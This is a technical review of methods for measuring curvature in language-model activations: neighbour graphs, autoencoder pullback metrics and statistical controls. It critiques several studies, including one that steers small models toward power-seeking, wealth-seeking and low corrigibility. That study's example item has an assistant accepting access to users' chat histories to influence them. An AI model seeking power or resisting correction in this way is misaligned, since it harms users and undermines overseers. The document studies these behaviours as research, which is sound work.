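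In another experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues trained a small network to predict video frames of a car in a valley, and fitted a curve to its activations for different car positions. Distances along the activation and output curves had a correlation of 0.996, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distance. But the "output" here was a set of probabilities over positions, which they calculated from the activation's distance to points on the fitted activation curve. The output curve's shape therefore depends on the activation curve's, which builds in the agreement between them. The 0.06 is more informative. Frames at the wall and at the goal have similar activations, so the activation curve nearly closes on itself, and the straight-line distance between these two distant positions is small.

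All of these fits need labelled centroids and a layout chosen in advance. Oozeer and colleagues try to remove this requirement by learning the geometry from the activations.

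## Estimating geodesics without a known order: neighbour graphs and autoencoders

Oozeer and colleagues train an encoder on distances between the model's outputs, so their method doesn't need a known order. Two older methods use only the activations, and researchers can apply them even to traits such as humour or power-seeking. One links neighbouring points into a graph and measures distance along the links. The other trains an autoencoder and measures distance along the surface it learns. Both can give a large distortion ratio even when the data is perfectly flat.

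### Shortest paths through a neighbour graph

The graph method comes from Isomap, which Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford published in 2000 as a way to lay out curved data in fewer dimensions. The method links each point to its k nearest neighbours and gives each link its straight-line length. It then estimates the geodesic distance between two points as the length of the shortest route along the links, which a standard algorithm finds quickly. Dividing this estimate by the straight-line distance between the two points gives the distortion ratio.

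This works well on clean data. For 100 points spaced evenly around a circle, with k = 10, the route between opposite points is 1.56 times as long as the straight line between them, and the true value is 1.57.

Noise changes the result drastically. Take a flat line of length 10 in 4,096 dimensions, put a point on it every 0.1, and add independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every coordinate. That sounds negligible, but it accumulates over the coordinates. The squared distance between any two points grows by about

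4,096 × 2 × 0.01² = 0.82,

so two points a distance s apart on the line are about √(s² + 0.82) apart in the full space. Adjacent points, which should be 0.1 apart, are 0.91 apart.

With k = 10, each point links to five neighbours on either side. The longest links span 0.5 units along the line and have a length of √(0.25 + 0.82), or 1.03. A route from one end to the other needs 20 of these links and has a length of 20.7, while the straight-line distance between the ends is 10.04. The ratio is about 2.06, even though nothing is curved. With k = 40, the longest links span 2 units and the route needs only five, so the ratio falls to 1.09.

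(These figures ignore a small effect at the ends of the line, where all of a point's neighbours are on one side and its links reach twice as far. If the graph keeps a link whenever either point lists the other, the end-to-end ratios are about 1.92 and 1.04.)

The noise adds to the straight-line distance only once, but it adds to the route at every link. For distant points the ratio is roughly

√(1 + 2Dσ²/a²),

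where D is the number of dimensions, σ the noise per coordinate and a the length of line that one link spans. More data makes the problem worse if k stays the same, because a shrinks. With a point every 0.05 instead of every 0.1, and k still at 10, the ratio rises above 3.

Projecting onto the top 20 principal components first still leaves roughly a fifth of the noise, because a sample of 101 points spans at most 100 directions and all the noise lies within them. The remaining noise is enough to give a ratio of about 1.3 at k = 10.

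### A ratio that follows k more than the model

Published measurements show the same dependence on k. In *A Navigable Manifold of Hypothesized Consciousness-Spectrum States in Language Model Representations*, Zhao (2026) applied the graph method to four text-embedding models, which turn each sentence into one vector. The sentences express seven states that Zhao ordered from "Collapse" to "Unity", and one at the lower end is "I feel worthless no matter what I do". The table gives the mean ratio of graph distance to straight-line distance, which Zhao calls stretch, with the median in brackets.

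| Model | k = 10 | k = 15 | k = 20 | k = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE | 2.36 (2.35) | 2.12 (2.22) | 1.97 (2.11) | 1.82 (1.72) |
| MPNet | 2.41 (2.41) | 2.16 (2.29) | 2.02 (2.16) | 1.84 (1.75) |
| MiniLM | 2.39 (2.44) | 2.16 (2.33) | 2.02 (1.88) | 1.85 (1.76) |
| Qwen | 2.35 (2.36) | 2.12 (2.24) | 1.99 (2.11) | 1.82 (1.73) |

Raising k from 10 to 30 lowers every mean stretch by more than 0.5, while the four models never differ by more than 0.06 at the same k. The stretch hardly reflects differences in how well the models separate the states. At k = 10, 54% of BGE's links join two sentences from the same state, compared with 44% of MiniLM's.

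Points with no structure would give similar numbers. Suppose 1,000 points are all equally far apart, and each links to k others at random. The ratio for a pair is then the number of links on the shortest path between them, which averages about 2.6 for k = 10 and 2.0 for k = 30. The comparison is rough, because these averages also depend on the number of points, but it shows that a stretch of 2 can arise without a curved surface.

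The medians also suggest that the ratios depend strongly on the number of links. Between k = 20 and k = 30, the medians for BGE, MPNet and Qwen drop by about 0.4, while the means drop by less than 0.2. We would expect this if the ratios cluster by the number of links and the typical pair goes from needing three links to two.

Zhao takes ratios above 1 as a sign of non-Euclidean structure, and points out that the ratio is lower within a state than between distant states. Neither observation is safe evidence of bending, because the ratio also exceeds 1 and rises with distance on noisy flat data. On the noisy flat line with k = 10, two points 0.5 apart share a link and have a ratio of exactly 1. The ratio is 1.53 for points 1 unit apart and approaches 2.06 only for distant points.

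Zhao also rescaled every embedding to length 1, which puts them all on a sphere. The sphere's curvature accounts for only a little of the stretch, because the distance along the sphere between points up to a right angle apart is at most 1.11 times the straight-line distance.

### Shortcuts

A small k inflates the ratio. A larger k reduces this error, but its longer links cut across the bends that the measurement is supposed to detect. To show both errors, we can bend the noisy line into a circle with a circumference of 10, keeping the same spacing and noise. The table gives the expected ratio between the ends of the line, ignoring the end effect, and between opposite points on the circle.

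| k | Flat line (true ratio 1.00) | Circle (true ratio 1.57) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.06 | 3.12 |
| 20 | 1.34 | 2.02 |
| 40 | 1.09 | 1.66 |
| 50 | 1.06 | 1.47 |
| 80 | 1.03 | 1.36 |

No value of k is right for both shapes. Once k is large enough to bring the flat line within 6% of its true ratio, the circle's ratio is too low. The circle's ratio also skips over its true value, dropping from 1.66 to 1.47 once two links are enough to connect opposite points.

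Comparing the ratios for curved and flat data at the same k is much more reliable than using either ratio alone. Up to k = 40, the circle's ratio stays about 1.5 times the line's, even though both fall by almost half. The comparison only works if the flat data have the same noise and spacing as the curved data.

Shortcuts cause the largest errors where a curve nearly meets itself. Suppose an open curve runs 350 degrees around a circle of radius 1, with a point every 0.05 and no noise. Its two ends are 6.1 apart along the curve but only 0.17 apart in a straight line, so the true ratio of the two distances is 35. The three nearest neighbours of an end point lie on its own part of the curve, but the fourth is the other end. The estimated ratio is therefore correct with k = 3 but falls to 1 with k = 4, because the graph then links the two ends directly. The curve of car positions in the network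 that Wurgaft and colleagues trained has roughly this shape.

A neighbour graph can also split into separate pieces with no path between them. With 200 prompts for each weekday, for example, any k below 200 can leave the seven days unconnected. Raising k until the graph connects creates paths between the days, but the lengths of those paths then depend on a few long links that happen to join one day to another.

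### Weighted links and random walks

Some researchers change the length of the links instead of k. Xu, Xu and Wu (2026), in *PersonaManifold*, collected activations from three open models while each played about 2,000 personas, such as "a conflict-averse pediatrician who prioritizes harmony". They averaged each persona's activations over 40 questions and linked the averages into a neighbour graph, treating links as shorter in directions where nearby personas vary a lot and longer where they vary little.

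The test used triplets of personas in which two respond similarly to a set of situations and the third responds differently. A distance passes if it puts the similar pair closer together, and guessing would give 50%. In Llama 3.1 8B, straight-line distance passed 62.1% of the time, ordinary graph distance 65.8% and the weighted version 68.2%.

This is a better kind of evidence than a ratio because it tests the distances against something outside the activations. But it doesn't isolate curvature, because a route through a graph also stays in regions with plenty of data, which could help even on a flat surface if the data were unevenly spread. Rescaling all directions once, with no graph, already gave 64.3%.

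Xu and colleagues also use the ratio of weighted distance to straight-line distance, and treat a value near 1 as a sign that the manifold is locally flat. As printed, this ratio seems to mix units. The weighted distance is measured in local standard deviations, so doubling every activation would barely change it but would double the straight-line distance. The ratio would roughly halve even though the manifold's shape stayed the same.

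Another option is to use many random walks instead of the shortest route. Oozeer and colleagues use PHATE, a method of this kind, as one of two possible training targets for their encoder. PHATE starts random walks from each point of a neighbour graph and treats two points as close if their walks tend to end in the same places. A single false link then does less harm, because only a small share of the walks cross it. But PHATE compares logarithms of probabilities, so its distances cannot be compared with activation distances in a distortion ratio either.

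Graph methods build paths only from links between observed points, which are sparse when the intrinsic dimension is high. Xu and colleagues estimate an intrinsic dimension of 15 to 23 for their personas. If 2,000 points fill a 20-dimensional ball evenly, the tenth nearest neighbour of a point at the centre is about 77% of the way to the edge. Links that long cannot follow a curved surface closely. An autoencoder interpolates the surface between the points, but the interpolation may be wrong.

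### Learning a surface with an autoencoder

Raval and colleagues used autoencoders to measure distortion for eight behaviours and traits in two small language models. They trained a group of variational autoencoders on the activations for each one. A variational autoencoder has two parts. An encoder turns each activation into a short list of numbers, its latent coordinates, and a decoder tries to rebuild the activation from them. Training minimises

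reconstruction error + β × penalty,

where the penalty keeps the latent coordinates close to a standard bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1, and β sets its weight. As the latent coordinates vary, the decoder's output sweeps out a surface in activation space. The encoder gives the two end points of a path, and the decoder determines how long the path is.

In *Latent Space Oddity*, Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg (2017) observed that distances between latent coordinates "lack physical units" and depend on details of the network. They proposed measuring each small latent step by how far it moves the decoder's output.

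The tool for this is the Jacobian, J, a table of the decoder's derivatives. It gives the change in every output coordinate for a small change in each latent coordinate. A small latent step v moves the output by Jv, and the squared length of that movement is

vᵀ(JᵀJ)v.

The matrix JᵀJ is the pullback metric, and it usually varies from point to point in latent space. Adding up the lengths of the small steps along a latent path under this metric gives the path's length in activation space.

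Clustering by pullback distance can recover structure that clustering by straight-line latent distance misses. Arvanitidis and colleagues clustered images of handwritten digits with a standard algorithm, using each distance in turn. Switching to the pullback distance raised agreement with the true labels from 78% to 94% for the digits 0, 1 and 2, and from 65% to 81% for 5, 6 and 9.

The next step is to find the shortest path. Raval and colleagues represent a path as a series of points, keep its ends fixed, and move the points in between to minimise the path's energy, which is the sum of the squared step lengths, apart from a constant factor. Syrota, Moreno-Muñoz and Hauberg (2024) explain in *Decoder ensembling for learned latent geometries* that the path with the least energy is also a shortest path, and that its steps all have the same length.

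If a path of length 10 is divided into ten steps of 1, the squares of the steps add up to 10. With five steps of 0.5 and five of 1.5, they add up to 12.5, so minimising the sum of squares favours even spacing. Minimising length alone would not distinguish the two spacings, and the points could bunch together. If the optimisation stops too early, the path is longer than the geodesic and the ratio is too high.

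Finally, Raval and colleagues divide each geodesic length by a straight-line distance and average the result over random pairs of activations.

### A length in one unit divided by a length in another

The problem is in the last step. The formula as printed is

ρ = (length of the geodesic) / ‖z₁ − z₂‖,

where z₁ and z₂ are the latent coordinates of the two activations. The numerator is a length in activation space. The denominator is a latent distance, which is exactly the quantity that Arvanitidis and colleagues set out to replace.

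A flat decoder with two latent coordinates might stretch the first by 3 and the second by 1. Its surface is a plane, so every geodesic is a straight line and the true distortion ratio is always 1. The printed ratio, however, is 3 for two points that differ only in the first coordinate and 1 for two that differ only in the second. For points that differ equally in both, it is √((9 + 1)/2), or 2.24. Its average over all directions is 2.13.

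This decoder is realistic because training keeps the spread of each latent coordinate near 1, so the decoder has to stretch the coordinates to match the spread of the real activations. A flat cloud of activations with a standard deviation of 3 in one direction and 1 in another would produce roughly these stretches. The printed ratio then measures how spread out the activations are more than how much they bend.

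A circle gives an equally odd result. If the latent coordinate is the angle, the printed ratio is exactly 1 for every pair of points on a circle of radius 1, as if the circle were flat, and 5 for every pair on a circle of radius 5. The true ratios are the same for both circles and never exceed 1.57.

Standardising the activations first would not solve this. If they have 2,048 entries, each with a variance of 1, and ten latent coordinates capture half of the total variance on a flat surface, each coordinate accounts for a variance of about 102. A typical printed ratio is then about 10. If twenty coordinates captured the same share, it would be about 7.

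Raval and colleagues interpret values near 1 as locally flat geometry and much larger values as strong distortion. Neither interpretation follows from the printed formula. In an article about the work, the team repeats the formula and promises to release the code. The calculation may have rescaled one of the two distances, in which case only the description is wrong, and the code could show this. Without the code, the published ratios can't be used as measurements of bending.

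The repair is simple. If f is the decoder, the denominator should be the distance between the two decoded points:

ρ = (length of the geodesic) / ‖f(z₁) − f(z₂)‖.

Both lengths are now in activation units. The flat decoder has a ratio of 1 in every direction, and the circle has its correct ratio whatever its radius. The ratio also stays the same if another training run arranges the same surface differently in latent space, because neither the geodesic length nor the decoded points change.

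Dividing the geodesic's length by the distance between the original activations would be a mistake, even though the units match. The originals can be much further apart than their decoded versions because they differ in ways the autoencoder does not reproduce. If two decoded points are 5 apart and the missing parts differ by 12 in a perpendicular direction, the originals are 13 apart. A geodesic of length 6 between the decoded points would then have a ratio of 0.46, which is impossible because a path cannot be shorter than the straight line between its endpoints.

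### Do separate autoencoders share coordinates?

Raval and colleagues trained several autoencoders to capture uncertainty about the surface, then averaged their pullback metrics. Averaging makes sense only if the same latent coordinates refer to the same activation in every autoencoder, which ordinary training doesn't ensure. For instance, rotating the latent space changes neither the bell curve nor the reconstruction if the decoder undoes the rotation. Syrota and colleagues describe a much larger family of smooth distortions that also leave the model's fit to the data unchanged.

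Suppose a second autoencoder learns the same plane as the flat decoder but with the two coordinates swapped, so that it stretches the first by 1 and the second by 3. Both autoencoders describe the plane correctly, but the averaged metric gives each direction a squared stretch of (9 + 1)/2 = 5. A unit step in either direction then has a length of 2.24, which matches neither autoencoder. With curved surfaces, averaging might combine a bend around Wednesday in one autoencoder with a flat region around Sunday in another.

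Syrota and colleagues, whose method Raval and colleagues cite, avoid this by training one encoder with several decoders. For each small batch of data, they pick a decoder at random and update it together with the shared encoder, so all the decoders learn to decode the same coordinates. Raval and colleagues instead describe training each autoencoder, with its own encoder and decoder, independently from a different random start. They also don't specify which encoder supplies the end points. Again, the code might show that they did something more sensible than they describe.

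There are two ways to do this properly. With a shared encoder, one can keep the averaged metric and divide by the root mean square of the decoded distances, one from each decoder. The result is never less than 1, and it is exactly 1 if all the decoders are flat, even when they stretch by different amounts. With separate autoencoders, one can calculate a complete ratio within each and compare the results. The spread of these ratios also shows how much the answer depends on the training run.

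### Paths through regions without data

Besides measuring uncertainty, a group of decoders can help keep shortest paths close to the data. Suppose activations form a ring and the autoencoder has two latent coordinates. A single decoder will produce some output for the middle of the ring, although it had no training data there. If it fills the middle with a flat disc, the shortest path between opposite points goes straight across, and the ratio of path length to straight-line distance is 1 instead of the 1.57 measured along the ring.

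Arvanitidis and colleagues dealt with this by making uncertain regions expensive to cross. Their decoder predicts a variance as well as an average output, and the metric has one term for each:

JᵀJ for the average output + JᵀJ for the standard deviation.

Paths then avoid places where the uncertainty rises steeply. Ordinary networks were found not to reliably predict high variance away from the data, so the method uses a network whose variance always grows with distance from the training points.

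Using several decoders has a similar effect, because their outputs tend to match near the data and differ elsewhere. Averaging their metrics gives the metric of the average decoder plus a term for the differences between decoders. But Syrota and colleagues found that paths based on this average still did not follow the data as closely as they had hoped. They suspect that the decoders are too similar because they all train on the same points. Raval and colleagues describe this kind of averaged metric, so some of their paths may well cut across empty regions, which would make the ratio too low.

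To keep paths closer to the data, Syrota and colleagues changed the energy. For each step, they decode the start with one randomly chosen decoder and the end with another, so any difference between the decoders makes the step longer. The result is no longer a length, because splitting the same path into more steps adds this difference more times. The modified energy is therefore useful for finding a path but not for measuring its length, which should be done with an ordinary decoder.

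The number of latent coordinates also affects the estimate. With only one, an autoencoder has to cut a ring open. If it cuts the circle of weekdays between Sunday and Monday, the path between those two days goes through all the others, and the ratio of path length to straight-line distance is 6.2 instead of 1.03. With two coordinates, the ratio can be 1 if the path runs straight across the gap between the two days. Because the intrinsic dimension is uncertain, the measurement is worth repeating with several sizes of latent space.

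Even a well-calculated ratio describes the decoder's surface, which may be smoother than the data. *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models* (2017) found "surprisingly little curvature" in the surfaces that variational autoencoders learned from photographs of faces and house numbers, and straight lines in latent space were close to geodesics. The photographs may lie on gently curved surfaces, or the autoencoders may have smoothed out the finer bends. Either could produce a low ratio, so the ratio should be reported with the reconstruction error on held-out activations, because a decoder that misses much of the variation may also miss much of the bending.

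## Controls that separate curvature from artefacts

Mixed units and noisy neighbour graphs cause errors in particular estimators, but the way researchers rescale, sample and plot activations can cause errors in any estimator. The best way to control for these errors is to run the whole measurement on artificial data with a known ratio, then see how much of the real result remains after accounting for the error found there.

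### Normalisation

Normalising activations to unit length turns straight lines into arcs, and an arc's distortion ratio depends only on the angle between the activations at its ends. The ratio is 1.02 for two activations with a cosine similarity of 0.8, 1.11 for perpendicular ones, and never more than 1.57. Normalisation can therefore explain a ratio slightly above 1, but not a ratio of 2. Subtracting the mean first tends to increase the effect, because centred activations are usually closer to perpendicular.

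Many networks also normalise internally, including the image encoder in the video model that Wurgaft and colleagues trained. Normalisation alone can bend a straight line into at most half a circle. That would still give a correlation of about 0.99, so it can't explain the correlation of 0.06 for car positions.

### Gaps and uneven samples

Raval and colleagues built their datasets from opposed answers. For traits such as humour, a language model wrote a neutral answer scoring 5–20 out of 100 and an exaggerated one scoring 90–100, with nothing in between. If the activations therefore form two clusters, about half of all random pairs have one point in each, and the path between those points has to cross a region without data.

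Averaging the metrics of several decoders is meant to steer paths around uncertain regions, but every path between these two clusters has to cross one, so averaging only makes the crossing longer. If the standard deviation of the decoders' slopes is as large as their mean, the squared length of each step doubles, and the ratio for the crossing is 1.41 even if both clusters are flat and the average decoder is straight.

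The error raises the ratios for pairs in different clusters above those for pairs in the same cluster, so the two sets of ratios should be reported separately. A more direct test is to add answers with intermediate scores. If the gap caused the high ratio, the ratio should fall as the gap fills.

Uneven sampling usually hides bending. For nearby points on a circle, the ratio of geodesic to straight-line distance exceeds 1 by an amount proportional to the square of their distance, so halving the distance cuts the excess to a quarter. Bernas and colleagues use an approximation in which the same holds on any smooth manifold.

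When most points lie in one part of a curve, most random pairs are close together. Their ratio of geodesic to straight-line distance is near 1, which pulls the average down. For points spread evenly around a circle, the mean ratio is 1.17. If 90% of them lie within a 30-degree arc, it falls to 1.04.

Frequent words could cause this kind of crowding. Bernas and colleagues tracked how far each token's input embedding strayed from its average position during training. In Pythia and SmolLM2 models, frequent tokens strayed less, with a correlation of about −0.5 between distance and log frequency. The correlation was only −0.2 in one EuroBERT model and slightly positive in another. Movement during training is only indirect evidence about activations, but it is still safer to use equal numbers of prompts for each concept value and to plot the ratio against distance as well as report its mean.

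### When an arch is real

Ordered data often form an arch, or "horseshoe", when plotted in two dimensions. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) explain one way this happens in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*. They took the votes of 401 members of the US House of Representatives and let d be the share of votes on which two members disagreed. Because d is most meaningful when it is small, they replaced it with 1 − e^(−d), which levels off at large distances. They then used multidimensional scaling, which places points so that their distances match a given table, and got two horseshoes, one for each party.

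The model places the members at equal intervals on a straight line from left to right. Multidimensional scaling would recover that line from exact distances. The arch appears because the formula compresses large distances more than small ones. For members at positions 0, 0.5 and 1, the two short distances become 0.39 and the long one becomes 0.63. The route through the middle member is then 1.24 times as long as the direct one, although the original line is straight.

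PCA on raw activations can't turn a straight line into an arch, because it rotates the data and drops some directions, and both steps keep straight lines straight. An arch that is clearly larger than the noise is therefore a real feature of the activation space, where the middle values lie off the line between the two ends. An arch in a plot from a method that compresses large distances first may be an artefact.

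A real arch can still be uninformative, because a random walk in thousands of dimensions also produces one. The walk's first three principal components are cosine waves that explain about 61%, 15% and 7% of the variance, and plotting the second against the first gives a parabola. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) discuss Shinn's related finding that PCA produces oscillating components from signals that are merely smooth and shifted in time or space. They warn that "diverse datasets can yield similar principal components".

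*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives an example from neuroscience in which the extra component is an artefact. Suppose every neuron follows the same bell-shaped signal z(t), with its own strength aᵢ, so the activity of the whole population moves along one straight line. If researchers record the neurons in different sessions, each signal may be shifted by a small time τᵢ:

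aᵢz(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t).

The last term adds a second direction, and PCA finds a curve that the brain never produced. Network activations don't have this problem, because all the entries of an activation vector come from the same forward pass. If some directions in activation space peak at age 30 and others at 31, the resulting curve is real.

Skipping values helps distinguish a smooth curve from a random walk. A path through every fourth value is almost as long as a path through all of them on a smooth curve, but only about half as long on a random walk. If the centroids are noisy, skipping values also shortens the path, by up to a factor of four.

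### Splines through few centroids

The language-model splines of Wurgaft and colleagues pass exactly through every centroid, so they also fit any noise in the centroids. (For car positions they used a smoothing spline, which doesn't have to pass through the centroids.) A useful check is to leave out one centroid, refit the curve and measure how far it misses that centroid. On a perfect circle of weekdays, a straight line from Tuesday to Thursday misses Wednesday by 0.38 of the radius, so a refitted spline that misses by at least that much has not captured the bend.

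Length alone is a poor sign of overshooting. Oozeer and colleagues steered a model along a spline through about 91 ages, and its output distribution moved a total Hellinger distance of 8.1 on average. They concluded that the spline overshoots, because the distance between any two distributions is at most 1. But two ages chosen at random are about 31 years apart on average, and the path visited 95% of the ages in between. If the outputs for neighbouring ages are 0.27 apart, a path could be this long without overshooting. Comparing its length with the summed distances between the model's natural outputs for the same ages, taken in order, would show whether it overshoots.

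### The matched flat cloud

The most important control is a flat Gaussian cloud with the same covariance and number of points as the real data. If this cloud can match the data's distortion ratio, the ratio is no evidence that the data have a more complex shape. Covariance describes how much the data vary in each direction and how the directions vary together, and it is all that PCA uses. Dyer and Kording illustrate PCA's limits with three datasets that have identical principal components: a single Gaussian cloud, a mixture of several, and a line drawing of a dinosaur.

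Suppose a concept has 11 ordered values with 10 prompts each. Neighbouring centroids are 2.0 apart and the two end centroids are 10.15 apart, so the path through all the centroids is 20 long and the ratio of path length to end-to-end distance is 1.97. Within each value, the prompts scatter with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of 1,500 dimensions, which gives a total variance of 15.

To build the flat comparison, place 11 groups of 10 points at intervals of 1 along a straight line and add the same scatter. Averaging 10 points leaves each centroid with a noise variance of 1.5, so every squared distance between centroids grows by 3:

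- neighbours: √(1² + 3) = 2.0
- ends: √(10² + 3) = 10.15

The ratio is again 20/10.15, or 1.97, so none of the apparent bending remains. The ratio would vary by only one or two hundredths between draws of the flat cloud here, so a ratio of 2.3 in the real data would have been clear evidence of a curve.

The artificial points have to go through every step that the real ones did, including normalisation and PCA. Opposed answers should be compared with two flat clusters, and unevenly sampled data with a cloud that has the same unevenness. The test can also miss real bends. A curve that winds through six dimensions has the same covariance as a six-dimensional cloud, but the cloud's points are much further from their neighbours, and a graph may give the cloud a higher ratio than the curve. Data can therefore be curved even if their ratio is no higher than the cloud's.

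### The remaining controls, in order

The next step is to check that the method finds curvature where it exists, using a sphere with the same noise and number of points as the real data. For random pairs on an ordinary sphere, the mean ratio of geodesic to straight-line distance is π − 2, or 1.14. As the number of dimensions grows, the mean approaches 1.11 because most pairs become nearly perpendicular. No pair on a fully sampled sphere should exceed 1.57, so a higher estimate means something is wrong. Raval and colleagues' test on patches of spheres is incomplete because they didn't compare the ratio with its exact value.

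The third control is to shuffle the concept labels. For a path through centroids, this means shuffling the order of the centroids to test whether the known order gives an unusually short path. Seven weekdays can form 360 loops. If they are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the loop in calendar order has a length of 6.1, and the average over all orders is 10.2. Shuffling lengthens the path, so it should raise the ratio rather than lower it to 1. The test is useless for an estimator that never uses the labels, such as an autoencoder trained on all the activations together. A set of prompts in the same format about an unrelated concept is a better comparison for such estimators.

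Held-out prompts can remove the effect of noise as well as guard against choosing a layer that looks good by chance. In the flat example, we can split each value's ten prompts into two halves and calculate a centroid from each half. Within either half, the squared distance between neighbouring centroids is about 7, even though the true value is 1. But each half also gives its own estimate of the step from one centroid to the next, and the dot product of the two estimates averages 1 because their noise is independent and cancels out. Ten steps of length 1 divided by an end-to-end distance of 10 give the correct ratio of 1.

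The two halves must be independent, however. Oozeer and colleagues split 1,029 weekday prompts (21 paraphrases of each of 49 facts) into 823 for training and 206 for validation. Since 823 is not a multiple of 21, at least one fact must have had paraphrases in both sets. If they split the prompts at random, almost every fact did, and the validation set mostly tested new wordings of facts from the training set.

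The next control is to repeat the whole calculation several times, each time with a new subset of prompts and any autoencoder retrained from a new random start. Sampling with replacement is risky for neighbour graphs because duplicate points become each other's nearest neighbours. Error bars based only on pairs of points leave out the variation between fits. Oozeer and colleagues report a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁹ for their weekday result, but it comes from 21 pairs of the same seven centroids and a single trained encoder.

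The last control is to vary the number of neighbours or latent coordinates in the same way for the real data and the flat cloud. A difference between them that persists across a reasonable range is much more convincing than one that appears at a single setting.

### Which controls the studies ran

The table covers two 2026 studies that measured distances along a fitted curve or surface.

| Control | Raval and colleagues | Wurgaft and colleagues |
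|---|---|---|
| Matched flat cloud | none | none |
| Known shape | patches of spheres, without a check against the exact ratio | none |
| Shuffled labels | none | none |
| Held-out prompts | for the steering method's fit, not for the ratio | none for the distances |
| Repeated fits | several autoencoders, averaged into one metric | none; error bars on steering results only |
| Several settings | number of components for steering, not latent size for the ratio | 64 components throughout |

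Wurgaft and colleagues compared their curves with straight-line distance, but this can't replace a control that uses a flat cloud of points, because a noisy path differs from a straight line even when the underlying space is flat. Zhao did run the last control, varying the number of neighbours.

Oozeer and colleagues didn't measure a distortion ratio, but for weekdays they checked their learned metric against the exact pullback metric, calculated through the rest of the network. Paths under the two metrics differed by an average of 0.2% of the distance between their endpoints. This is good evidence that the encoder approximates the network's own metric for weekdays, but they haven't repeated the check for the larger tasks.

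### A real manifold or a useful fit?

Researchers disagree about what a successful fit would establish. Wurgaft and colleagues call the activation manifold "a core object in the model's representation". Bernas and colleagues assume only that activations in each small neighbourhood lie near a smooth manifold, which may differ between neighbourhoods. Oozeer and colleagues make the most modest claim, that the manifold is a useful approximation in the sense that following it gives smoother changes in output.

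The claim that a manifold exists can't be tested on its own, because any finite set of points lies on some smooth curve if the curve can bend sharply enough. A testable claim has to limit the manifold's dimension, how sharply it bends and the amount of noise. For example, data could contradict the claim that ages lie on a one-dimensional curve with a reach of at least 1 and noise of at most 0.1 per coordinate.

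Theory offers some hope of testing such claims with modest amounts of data. Oozeer and colleagues cite a theorem by Aamari and Levrard in which the error in estimating tangent spaces shrinks roughly as

(log n / n)^(1/d),

where n is the number of points and d is the intrinsic dimension. The 4,096 dimensions of the ambient space don't appear in it. But the theorem requires independent samples, little noise and a smooth manifold with positive reach, and Oozeer and colleagues say they have verified none of this. The independence condition matters a great deal here. With d = 1, counting the 49 weekday facts instead of the 1,029 prompts makes the expression about twelve times larger.

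A claim that an approximation is useful can also be wrong. By Oozeer and colleagues' own measure, their learned geometry changed the output more naturally than a straight line or a spline for weekdays and months, but less naturally for letters and ages.

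## Comparing distortion between concepts

If distortion differs between concepts, researchers could use it to decide which concepts need more than a single steering direction. Raval and colleagues report such differences and argue that they explain when their nonlinear steering method works best, but their results support this explanation only weakly. In later experiments by another team, the advantage of nonlinear steering depended on the model at least as much as on the concept.

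### Four concepts in two small models

Raval and colleagues measured the ratio for self-awareness, wealth-seeking, power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to be corrected or shut down). They used multiple-choice questions written by a language model, with each question appearing once with the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the answer that doesn't. Self-awareness here means recognising that one is an AI, so a self-aware model asked what it had for breakfast answers that it doesn't eat. In one power-seeking question, the assistant is offered access to users' chat histories, and the power-seeking answer is to accept in order to influence users.

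The experiments use layer 10 of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and layer 22 of Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct, where the two kinds of answer are well separated. For each concept, the team drew 500 random pairs of activations and plotted the distribution of their ratios. They describe many ratios far above 1 and systematic differences between concepts, for instance between corrigibility and power-seeking, but give no means or medians. They show ratios for only four of the eight concepts they steered.

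The printed formula mixes units, so a concept can rank higher simply because its activations are more spread out. This could raise the ranking of self-awareness relative to power-seeking. The self-awareness questions cover 280 subtopics and the power-seeking questions cover 144, and more varied subject matter would tend to spread the activations.

### Steering through a kernel

Linear steering takes the average activation with the behaviour, subtracts the average without it, and adds a multiple of the difference to the activations while the model generates text. Every activation moves in the same direction by the same amount.

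The alternative, Curveball steering, uses kernel PCA, which is ordinary PCA on an expanded list of coordinates. A kernel is a formula that compares two activations x and y, in this case

k(x, y) = (x · y + c)ᵖ,

where c is a constant and p is usually 2 or 3. For activations with just two entries, with p = 2 and c = 1, it multiplies out to

1 + 2x₁y₁ + 2x₂y₂ + x₁²y₁² + x₂²y₂² + 2x₁x₂y₁y₂.

This is the dot product of the list (1, √2x₁, √2x₂, x₁², x₂², √2x₁x₂) with the same list for y, so the kernel compares squares and products of entries as well as the entries themselves. Computing it doesn't require writing out the list, which would have over two million items for Llama's 2,048 entries.

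Raval and colleagues keep the top 20 components of this expanded space. To steer, they convert the current activation to its 20 components, shift these in the direction from one class's average to the other's, and convert the result back to an activation. A fixed shift in the expanded space moves different activations by different amounts. For example, raising x₁² by 1 changes x₁ from 0 to 1, or from 10 to 10.05.

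The conversion back has to be approximate because most points in the expanded space don't correspond to any activation. For example, no activation has x₁ = 2 and x₁² = 5. For language models, the team fitted a regression that predicts the activation from its components.

Twenty components also leave out much of the original activation. To recover the missing part, the method converts the unsteered activation to components and back, then subtracts the result from the original. It adds this residual to the steered activation, so a shift of zero leaves the activation unchanged.

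### The steering results

The table gives the full results. For the four behaviours, the numbers are the largest increases in the probability of the matching answer, in percentage points. For the four traits, they are the increases in a 0–100 score that a language model gave to open-ended replies.

| Concept | Llama, Curveball | Llama, linear | Phi, Curveball | Phi, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
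| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

Curveball steering had the larger effect in seven of the eight comparisons on behaviours. For traits, linear steering did better in three of four cases on Llama, by a wide margin on rudeness, and the results on Phi were mixed. Two of the increases on Phi are 100 points, which is hard to take literally because every unsteered reply would have to score 0 and every steered reply 100.

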